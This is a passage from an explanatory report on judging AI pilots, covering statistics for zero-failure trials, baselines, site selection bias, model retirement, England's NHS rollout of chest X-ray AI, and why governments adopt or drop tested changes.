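| Check every draft | 8 | 2 |
| Check 49% of drafts | 14.1 | 11.2 |

With the longer check, the assistant is barely worth having unless adjusters can safely skip checking some drafts. The table also leaves out correction time. If one draft in twenty is wrong and the adjuster has to start again, that adds an average of one minute per case, halving the 2-minute saving.

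Partial review also lets some errors through. With a 12-minute check, going from full to partial review saves another 6 minutes a case, or about ten hours per hundred cases. If one of those hundred decisions goes out wrong as a result, the time saved may still be worthwhile if the error is a small overpayment, but not if it is a wrongly refused claim that leaves a family in a flooded house.

However, applying the 49% to whole claims is optimistic because Ahuja counted elements. If the doubtful elements are scattered across all the claims, the adjuster still has to open every file. The 49% is also an average, and results differed widely between tasks. On the summaries of real filings, the detectability score averaged 0.52, so a reviewer who used the stated confidence to decide which claims to check would have done little better than one who chose at random.

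Better models will not necessarily solve this. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and reviewers need that separation to decide which answers they can skip checking. It generally improved on a customer-service test but not on a test of general assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse.

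### What 500 clean cases can rule out

The insurer's pilot produced no serious failures in 500 claims. A formula called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result.

Let p be the true failure rate. One claim goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent claims all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

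(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n.

For 500 claims, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. The pilot cannot rule out a failure rate just under 0.6%, which would mean nearly 6,000 failures in a million claims. The true rate could be much lower, but to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims without a failure. At 500 claims every six months, that would take the pilot office thirty years. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem with miles instead of claims.

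If all twenty offices used the assistant, they would process 30,000 claims in eighteen months. The insurer therefore cannot gather the evidence about rare failures that would justify full deployment without nearly full deployment. An organisation that demands this evidence in advance will keep its pilot running indefinitely.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminded surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations that deaths could still happen. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, but the resulting limit can be well above the true rate.

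*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that such cautious limits can lead to bad decisions, and argues that people should use everything they know to estimate the risk. Suppose another insurer had found two failures in 20,000 similar claims with the same assistant. Combining the two records gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000, and it would be odd to plan for 60 times as many failures because the local pilot was small. This is a good argument for sharing results between organisations, but it works only if the other insurer's claims are similar, and a new system may have no such record.

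The rule also makes three assumptions that a pilot can easily break, and in each case the true limit is higher than 3/n:

- **The cases are independent.** An AI system tends to repeat a mistake on similar cases. If the 500 claims came from 50 storms, and the ten claims from each storm would all succeed or fail together, the insurer really has 50 cases and the limit is 6%.
- **The cases are representative.** If the pilot office passed all claims with overlapping policies to a specialist, the 500 clean claims reveal nothing about how the assistant handles them.
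- **Somebody would have noticed a failure.** If adjusters spot only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 1.2%. Customers who accept a wrongful refusal without complaining will not appear in the records at all.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check any claim that a treatment had no serious side effects by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long.

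### The missing baseline

A failure rate of 0.6% might be excellent for an insurance office, even though it sounds bad for an aircraft. If adjusters working alone make a serious mistake in 2% of claims, the assistant could be a large improvement even at 0.6%, the limit of what the pilot can rule out. But the pilot doesn't show how often adjusters make such mistakes. Ahuja's experiment also lacks a human comparison, since it requires 99% accuracy without showing whether the people who now do this paperwork achieve it.

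Managers without a baseline often ask users whether the tool helped, and users can be badly wrong. In July 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. As Dubach recounts, the programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. An employer relying on a questionnaire would have judged the tools a success.

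The 19% slowdown is out of date because it reflects the tools of early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that returning participants took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably did speed up the programmers, perhaps by much more than these estimates, because the experiment may have left out the programmers and tasks that AI helps most.

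People still estimate their own gains to be far higher than these measurements. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate was a threefold gain in speed. The respondents and tools differed from those in the trials, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in gains. But METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier participants' estimates had been, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group surveyed.

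The insurer should therefore measure its baseline before the adjusters get the assistant, because few may be willing to work without it later. It could also choose at random which claims go to the assistant during the pilot, as a hospital might with chest X-rays. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, draw on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies. They treat even thresholds set in advance as provisional, because an organisation can confirm a system's value only once it is in real use.

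### Favourable first sites

Even a randomised pilot with a good baseline shows the system's effect only in the places where it ran, and organisations rarely choose those places at random. They start where a manager is enthusiastic, the data are clean or the system suits the problem well. If the results there are better than they would be elsewhere, the pilot has site selection bias.

The best measurement of this bias comes from outside AI. The American company Opower sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips on using less. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used results from 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial was sound, and the letters were much the same everywhere, so differences in the results mostly reflected differences between the sites.

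In the first ten sites, which had about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by 1.7%. In the next 101 sites, the average cut was 1.26%. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the later results, adjusting for characteristics such as electric heating and house size. The predictions still overestimated the savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or between a third and a half. That error would have overstated the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

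Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did better. Power companies in wealthier and more environmentalist areas were keener to try the letters, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies often began with heavy users, who had more electricity to save, before moving on to other households. For-profit companies tended to join once others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less.

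An earlier experiment, on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, found effects three to six times larger than those at the first ten sites. The estimated benefit so fell at each step from proof of concept to early sites to wider use. Nobody had done anything wrong, because, as Allcott says, it is sensible to begin where a programme will work best.

An AI system's effect may vary even more between sites than a letter's, because it depends on local software, records and habits. A pilot can also understate the benefit, because an office that volunteers may already be so well organised that the assistant has little to improve, while a struggling office would gain more. The insurer could reduce this bias by drawing lots among its twenty offices or by deliberately including a difficult one. Running more pilots in offices that volunteer would not help much, since ten large trials were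 not enough to predict the results of Opower's programme.

Allcott found that randomised results from other sites still predicted the effect at a given site more accurately than before-and-after comparisons at the site itself.

### When the model changes

The insurer's evidence covers only one version of the assistant. Most organisations rent the underlying model from a provider, who eventually withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has to replace a model roughly every twelve months. At that pace, the insurer's pilot office would handle only 1,000 claims with each model. Even if every claim went well, the limit given by the rule of three would fall no lower than 0.3% before a new model restarted the count.

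A newer model is usually better on average, but it may be worse on particular cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. But on 5% to 8.3% of the questions, depending on the test, the newer model was reliably worse, meaning its chance of answering correctly was at least 20 percentage points lower.

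Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so the share may be lower in routine office work. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points. Almost all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not have noticed the change, but software that requires an exact format could have stopped working.

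When a provider retires a model, organisations may have little time to test its replacement. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, while OpenAI promises six months for most models and as little as two weeks for previews. Kim studied thousands of changes that programmers made to open-source applications after a provider announced a model's retirement. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the old model had shut down, and fewer than 5% of the programmers' notes mentioned any set of tests for the new one. Many of these applications were probably hobby projects or no longer in use, so companies may be better prepared.

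Behaviour can also seem to change without an announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a case in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but ordinary variation between runs could explain the result equally well. An organisation cannot tell which explanation is right unless it knows how much a system's answers vary when the model has not changed.

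Bad results go out of date as well. An insurer that cancelled a pilot in 2025 because the drafts were poor has learned little about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

Repeating the whole pilot for each new model would take six months out of every twelve. The insurer could save time by keeping its 500 pilot claims, with decisions that experienced adjusters have verified, and running them through each new model several times before switching. This would catch many of the errors that Xu and Wu describe and measure how much the answers vary from run to run. But it wouldn't test how adjusters respond to the new drafts. For example, they may check the model's work less carefully if it writes more persuasively.

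## What happened to AI pilots in hospitals?

England's National Health Service (NHS) has spent more than three years putting AI software for reading chest X-rays into its hospitals, and researchers have followed the programme closely. Most hospital organisations in the first round got the software, usually at least about a year late, and the government has now decided to extend it to all the others. A large randomised trial has found that moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, one of the software's main uses, did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses.

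### What NICE asked for in 2023

A chest X-ray is often the first test for a patient whose GP suspects lung cancer. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer reads it and writes a report. If something looks suspicious, the patient has a CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail. English hospitals take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year and are short of people to read them. AI software can mark suspicious areas for the reader, or sort the queue so that someone reads the most worrying images first.

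The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth using. For NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), a committee assessed 14 products, ten of which had no evidence at all. Its reviewers at first found no published studies of patients referred by GPs. They widened the search and found six studies that compared specialists with and without AI help, and five that compared AI alone with a specialist. Only one of the 11 clearly involved GP patients. All 11 used existing images, and some left out poor-quality X-rays or small nodules.

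The source of the patients matters because most people whom a GP sends for a chest X-ray do not have cancer, and those who do may have it at an earlier stage than emergency department patients, which makes it harder to spot. The committee in effect had only a few proofs of concept to consider, since none of the studies amounted to a pilot.

NICE concluded that the NHS should not use the software for clinical decisions until there was more evidence. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it, but only alongside a clinician's own review and as part of an evaluation. The committee thought that sorting the queue might be the most valuable function, because it could shorten the wait for a CT scan, but worried that false alarms could overload the CT service. It asked for research on time to diagnosis, CT referrals, reporting time, accuracy and cost, but its recommendations did not specify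 what results would be good enough.

In June 2023, three months before the guidance came out, the government announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to put such software into hospitals. NICE now lists evaluations of that programme among the ways to fill the gaps in the evidence. Deploying first and learning from the results can be reasonable if hospitals can measure those results and somebody acts on them, since some evidence comes only from wide use.

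### Where the time went

The Fund covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the NHS organisations that run general hospitals, though NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page gives 64. Twelve imaging networks, regional groups of trusts that cooperate on scanning, chose the products. NHS England, which ran the programme, expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and the first hospitals to start using the software in December.

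Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other sessions, and 166 documents. The three networks that they studied most closely signed their contracts four, six and ten months late:

| | Contract signed | In use from |
|---|---|---|
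| Plan | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Across the whole programme, 24 trusts were using the software by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. The other 23 were still not using it a year and a half after the planned start.

Choosing a product was slow. Each network had to assemble a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others to score between four and nine bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and suppliers sent so much technical paperwork that it was easy to miss important details. Sixteen suppliers bid and only two won contracts. Every network then had to deal with losing suppliers' queries, which ranged from requests for feedback to suggestions of bias and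 legal challenges.

The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, the trusts agreed to adopt a contract signed by an appointed lead trust, while in others each trust signed its own. These arrangements added several more weeks.

After that, each trust had to connect the software to the systems that manage its radiology work and store its images. Trusts in the same network often used different systems, so technical staff had to repeat the job at each one. One network avoided this because its trusts already shared systems. Another took the opportunity to move all its trusts to a common image store, which may help with future AI tools but delayed this one.

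Each trust also required its own approvals for patient safety and data protection, often on its own forms, and the committees that gave them sometimes met infrequently. Many trusts could not or would not process another trust's paperwork. At one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up approval by joining an extended project meeting to go through the list of hazards. Interviewees thought a dedicated project manager made a big difference, but many trusts left the organising to staff who already had full-time jobs.

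Before going live, some hospitals ran the software in "shadow mode", where it analysed real X-rays but nobody used the results. Suppliers trained a few enthusiastic clinicians, who then trained their colleagues. Some senior doctors asked who would be accountable if the AI missed something, but the training did not cover this.

NHS England released money only after receiving baseline data on how each X-ray service performed before it started using AI. Seven of the ten networks struggled to provide this data quickly because the figures were in separate systems that staff had to link by hand.

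Apart from the baseline and the testing, little of this work could have shown a hospital whether the software helped. Most of it was routine administration, much of it repeated from trust to trust. The 23 late trusts had already decided to deploy, so they were not strictly in purgatory, but a survey in June 2025 that counted AI projects "not in production" would have included them all. The early lessons in Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) include simpler approvals and possibly a single national purchase, which would spare each network from running its own competition.

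### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

Between July 2023 and December 2024, five English trusts took part in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of using AI to prioritise chest X-rays. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE had cited the trial as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions. The trial used qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai and one of the ten products for which NICE's committee had found no evidence.

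The software analysed every X-ray in the trial, and the person writing the report could always see its markings. On randomly chosen days at each site, the software also alerted staff to any X-ray it classed as suspicious, so that someone could report it immediately. On the other days it sent no alerts, so the two groups of X-rays differed only in how they were queued for reporting. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer.

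| Median time from X-ray to | Without queue-sorting | With queue-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, and cancers were no more likely to be at an early stage. Patients waited longer for a CT scan than for a diagnosis because the 53 days include every later scan, many of them for unrelated problems. The scans within 14 days are a better guide to the follow-up that the X-ray led to.

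If the full 13-hour gain had carried through to diagnosis, it would have shortened the typical patient's 46-day wait by only roughly 1%. The gain was probably larger for suspicious X-rays, since the 13-hour median includes normal ones. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten days.

Most of the wait comes after the X-ray report. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Woznitza, the radiographer who led the trial, in *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre). Somebody has to tell the patient, book the CT scan, find a clinic appointment and arrange a meeting of specialists. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. Of the 2,766 CT scans done within two weeks, only 477 met the 72-hour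 limit, split almost equally between days with and without AI prioritisation.

An earlier study by members of the same team had changed more of the process. A radiographer, rather than software, read each X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study had only 49 cancers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that a fast reading helps if a CT scanner is available to follow it up.

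Woznitza and colleagues describe the lack of effect as conclusive. That is fair for CT scans, where they had more than 6,600 in each group, but for diagnosis the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower. On a 46-day wait, that could mean a gain or loss of about a week.

The trial also cannot show whether the software is worth having, because it ran on both kinds of day. Woznitza and colleagues doubt that a comparison with no AI would find a meaningful difference in waiting times, but the trial did not test this. Some of their data point to a possible benefit. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software had flagged the X-ray as abnormal but the human reader had reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. Some of the 53 might have learned of their cancer months earlier if the reader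 had followed up the flag.

Those 53 patients are hard to pick out. The software and the human report disagreed about at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action in 4,994, about one in five. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which matches only if it includes the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Following up every flag would therefore take a lot of checking and lead to some CT scans that patients did not need.

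### Four days against eight

In June 2026, less than three months after the trial was published, the government announced £20 million to put AI chest X-ray software into every NHS trust in England by 2029. About half of the trusts already had it. The government's press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology proven and does not mention LungIMPACT. According to the early data it cites, radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously".

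Read literally, that compares all scans now with the hardest scans before, which would make almost any tool look good. Rob Dale, head of AI diagnostics at NHS England, gave clearer figures in a podcast. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), a Civil Service World article by KPMG, the consultancy that co-produces the podcast, reports that turnaround fell from about eight days to four for abnormal X-rays and from five days to four for all X-rays. The drop from eight days to four is therefore a like-for-like comparison for abnormal cases, but the overall gain was one day. The data came from 25 trusts, according to The Independent's *£20m artificial intelligence tech ‘will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions’* (2026).

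| | LungIMPACT | Government figures |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Days with and without AI queue-sorting | Before and after the AI arrived |
| Did the comparison group have AI? | Yes | No |
| Random allocation? | Yes, by day | No |
| Time to report | Median for all X-rays: 47 hours to 34 | Abnormal X-rays: 8 days to 4; all X-rays: 5 days to 4 |
| Time to diagnosis | 46 days to 44, not significant | Not given |

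The two sets of results are compatible. Both show faster reports, and the trusts behind the government's figures may have gained more because their queues were longer. The disagreement is about what faster reports lead to. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, described the four days saved as "a much quicker path to treatment or reassurance". Quicker reassurance is plausible, because a patient with a normal X-ray may need nothing more than the report. LungIMPACT gives reason to doubt that treatment is quicker, but it does not rule this out, because four days is about 9% of a 46-day wait and a reduction of that size lies within the trial's confidence interval.

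It is also unclear how much of the four days is due to the AI. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that some networks were reorganising their reporting services and standardising their codes at about the same time. Some of these changes seemed to be reducing backlogs before the AI went live. A Scottish evaluation that Woznitza and colleagues discuss had the same problem. The average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after a hospital introduced AI, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process.

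The government also claims that AI has given more than 4 million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. This figure looks like a count of everyone whose X-ray the software processed, since nobody knows how long each patient would have waited without it.

By then, the programme's official evaluators had studied the software in use, and three of them summarised the results in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview published eight days before the trial. Where they could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer, and these were more likely than less urgent images to have a report within 24 hours. But the number of patients sent for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the evaluators could not establish why. Results were better where CT scanners had spare capacity, which fits the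 bottleneck Woznitza described.

Costs were lower than just before deployment, though the evaluators had incomplete data on what it cost to introduce the software. The health gain, measured in quality-adjusted life years (which combine length and quality of life), was negligible. Staff generally liked having the software as a second check. At one site the supplier went bankrupt and the trust had to stop using its tool, a risk to consider before making a single national purchase.

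Dale's main advice to other parts of government is to decide in advance how to measure success and have the means to do it ready. The Nuffield Trust interview suggests that the programme only partly managed this. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, and their ability to do so was apparently not a factor in which trusts got funding. The 25 trusts that supplied figures may also be better organised than the rest.

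There is still a case for the 2026 decision. The sum is modest by NHS standards, patients with normal X-rays may get their results sooner, and the software may help find cancers that readers miss. Hospitals could also leave out the queue-sorting, as Woznitza and colleagues recommend, and save the cost of setting it up. But spending the money on CT appointments might help cancer patients more.

The software went from trial to national policy without the evidence that NICE had asked for. In March 2026, Woznitza and colleagues wrote that NICE had still not recommended any AI product for reading chest X-rays. Missing evidence was not enough to keep the software in the pilot stage. It moved beyond that stage because a government wanted it in use, paid for it and had a national team working on the rollout. Even then, the administrative work took a year or more.

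### What the NHS AI Lab's pilots ran into

Many other hospital pilots in England got money for a trial but had no clear route to wider use. The government set up the NHS AI Lab in 2019 with an initial £250 million, and one of its schemes funded 86 AI pilots, from early feasibility tests to tools already running in several hospitals. Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues tried to explain why such tools so often fail to spread in *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* (2026). They interviewed 85 people, including NHS staff, suppliers and regulators. They also read 1,021 documents, observed 12 meetings and studied ten of the more advanced projects in detail. They identified 15 obstacles and traced them to four mechanisms that reinforce one another.

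They call one mechanism fragmented and project-based innovation pathways, meaning that funding and planning tend to stop when the pilot does. An adviser said that scale had been "an afterthought". One supplier learned only after the project started that it had to sign a commercial agreement with the NHS before it could go to market, which it expected to take about two years.

Governance is fragmented too. One regulator checks that a tool is safe, NICE judges whether it is worth the money, and each hospital organisation makes its own purchases. The health and technology ministries disagree about how much risk to accept and how fast to move. One product needed ministers' approval, but a general election disrupted the process.

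Another reason is that hospitals add AI to a service without redesigning the service around it. One interviewee warned against using AI as a "sticking plaster" on a badly organised process. These interviews lack measurements, but LungIMPACT shows how little a faster first step achieves when the later steps stay the same.

The last mechanism concerns markets and incentives. Suppliers may have to pay for years of development and evidence before they sell anything, while hospitals want savings that suppliers find hard to demonstrate. After one pilot, a supplier thought it would be a shame to switch its tool off, so it kept offering it to the hospitals for free in return for feedback and testing. Because the hospitals could keep the tool without paying, they had little reason to decide whether to buy it.

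According to these interviews, hospitals often have some evidence but do not trust results from elsewhere. Each potential buyer therefore wants its own evaluation, and suppliers have to start again every time. The hospitals have some reason for this, because the effects of the chest X-ray software varied between trusts. But as Allcott found with energy letters, a good randomised trial from elsewhere can be a better guide than a quick before-and-after comparison on site.

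Mozaffar and colleagues describe these obstacles well, but interviews cannshow how many of the 86 pilots stalled for each reason. NHS England commissioned the study and the Lab's leaders supplied the first list of interviewees, although the researchers added others and did the analysis independently. Suppliers are also more likely to blame procurement than their own product, so weak technology may be a more common cause than the four mechanisms suggest.

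### Breast screening and note-taking

The evidence for AI is much stronger in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, then two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

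The Swedish hospitals changed who read each image, so the time saved did not depend on any other department. In LungIMPACT, patients still had to go through several overstretched services before they could benefit from better reading. The breast trial also measured whether screening found cancers, and compared AI with an established way of working whose performance could be measured just as well.

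Even so, England has been more cautious with AI in breast screening than with chest X-rays. The large expansion of its use that the UK government announced in February 2025 was another trial, with nearly 700,000 women, although encouraging early results from Sweden were already available. This caution makes some sense, because the chest X-ray software adds a second opinion to a human reader's, whereas AI could replace one of the two readers in breast screening, making a mistake more likely to go unnoticed.

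Doctors adopted AI note-taking tools before the randomised evidence arrived. These tools, also called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. In October 2023, the doctors' group that serves Kaiser Permanente's patients in northern California made one available to 10,000 doctors and other staff. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3,442 doctors used it in about 300,000 consultations within ten weeks. In England, the AI Diagnostic Fund had not yet put its software into any hospital.

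Randomised trials followed about a year later, with modest results. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors in Los Angeles to one of two tools or to neither for two months. One tool reduced the time spent writing each note by about a tenth compared with no tool, and the other made no significant difference. In a smaller trial with 66 clinicians, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that a note-taking tool reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Newer tools may save more time.

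Note-taking tools avoid most of the obstacles that delayed the chest X-ray software. The doctor who uses the tool benefits the same day, without waiting for another department to change anything, and can stop using it just as quickly. This makes it easier to justify trying one with little evidence. The weak point is the doctor's check of each draft, because a tired doctor may sign a note with a wrong dose or a missing symptom. Measuring time saved or doctors' exhaustion would not detect such an error in the patient's record.

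## What happens to pilots in government, and does good evidence get them adopted?

Governments often drop changes that worked in a trial and sometimes keep ones that did not. The best study of what officials do after a trial concerns letters and emails rather than AI. It suggests that good results matter mainly where an office already has a routine that the change can fit into. Some of the best-known AI pilots in government have produced much weaker evidence than the letter and email trials did. A US federal rule also makes it easier to keep a risky AI system in pilot than to deploy it.

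### What 30 cities did with 73 trials

In 2015 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services, opened a North American office. Its staff helped US cities reword or create letters, postcards and emails so that more people would pay an overdue bill or turn up for a police entrance exam. The cities tested the messages in randomised trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities, including those that had failed. They spent a year contacting the city departments to find out which messages were still in use.

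The cities adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%, even though the messages had an unusually good chance of being adopted. They cost little, city staff had helped design them, and any legal or political objections had come up before the trial. On average, the messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

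That overall rate surprised nobody, since 118 researchers, officials and other forecasters had predicted 32% on average. They were wrong about which trials would lead to adoption. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in a short summary of the research, compare the predictions with what the cities did:

| Result of the trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement, or worse | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
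| Improvement that could be chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Statistically significant improvement | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |

Cities were therefore almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Effect size may have mattered a little more. Cities adopted 17% of the messages from the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% from the third with the largest, but this difference could also be due to chance.

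The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases (67%) where the trial changed an existing message, and kept the message in 6 of the 52 cases (12%) where it was new. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

Evidence seems to have counted for much more among the existing messages. There, adoption was 90% after a statistically significant result and 45% otherwise, which for 21 trials means 9 of 10 and 5 of 11. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for new messages:

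| Adopted | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New message | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

The numbers in each cell are small, and DellaVigna and colleagues found a weaker pattern when they used effect size instead of statistical significance. Even so, the cities kept one of the 23 new messages that clearly worked.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city that sends a business-tax letter every year will send one next year whatever the trial found, so someone only has to choose the wording. But after the trial of a new letter, someone has to arrange for staff to send it again. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing at all rather than a version with different wording.

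The trials did not randomize whether a message was existing or new, so something else could explain the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues tested several possibilities. The gap was just as large for emails and other online messages, so postage is not the main reason. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so the main reason is not that some cities are better run. Officials might have cared more about the existing messages, but a city would presumably go to the trouble of setting up a new message only if it had high hopes for it.

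The researchers also asked city officials what would most help them adopt a message that had worked. They surveyed officials responsible for 25 trials whose promising results had led to nothing, and 45 other officials who had not taken part. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

Assuming the effects would have lasted, the cities got about a third of the improvement from the messages they adopted that they could have had by adopting every message with a positive effect. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, gives the more cynical explanation that running a trial with a fashionable team is more exciting than implementing the result.

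### When mayors learned something new

An experiment in Brazil found that evidence can change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a national convention. They invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

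The researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group that had not been invited, 32% were sending tax reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Because only 38% of the invited mayors attended, the gain across everyone invited was about 4 points, which is still worthwhile for a short talk and a printed summary.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the research findings may have persuaded the mayors. Some may not have known that such letters existed, or the session may have reminded them that unpaid tax was a problem. A recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. But in a separate experiment on early-childhood programmes, officials were willing to give up something of value to learn a study's results, and on average they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They gave more weight to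 large studies than to small ones, though about a quarter of the officials did not change their minds.

The American and Brazilian results can be reconciled. The American cities had run the trials themselves, and of the 15 city contacts who mentioned their results years later, 14 remembered them correctly, so more information would not have helped them much. In Brazil, the information was new to many of the mayors, and it went straight to the person with the power to act on it, which is roughly what the American officials said they lacked.

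The effects were also of similar size. Attending the session led about one mayor in ten to start a practice they would not otherwise have had, and American cities kept about one new message in eight. The measures differ, but neither suggests that good evidence is usually enough to start something new. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more influence on cities already sending letters, although another model fitted the data about as well.

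### How far this applies to AI

If AI pilots work the same way, agencies should be more likely to adopt a system that improves a step they already perform than one that needs a new service around it. For example, an assistant that drafts replies to letters an agency already answers fits into an existing routine, while a public chatbot needs an owner, a budget and someone to correct its answers. Nobody has tested this prediction on a large set of AI pilots, but it is consistent with the quick spread of note-taking tools among doctors, who were already writing notes.

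The 27% rate is a poor forecast for AI pilots, which could be adopted more or less often. Changing the wording of a letter takes an afternoon. The chest X-ray software in English hospitals took a year or more to install, even though it also fitted into an existing routine. AI systems need security approvals, licences and continued checking, and a mistake can do more harm than a badly worded reminder. These differences should make AI harder to adopt. But ministers and vendors push AI in a way that nobody pushes reminder letters, which could make adoption more likely.

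When a city forgot about a new letter, it stopped sending it. An AI subscription may renew automatically, so the same neglect can keep a pilot running for years without anyone deciding whether to adopt it.

The letters were also much easier to evaluate. A city could count how many recipients had paid their bills and compare that with the count in a randomly chosen group that got a different letter or none. Few AI pilots in offices have such a clear outcome.

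### Two trials of the same assistant

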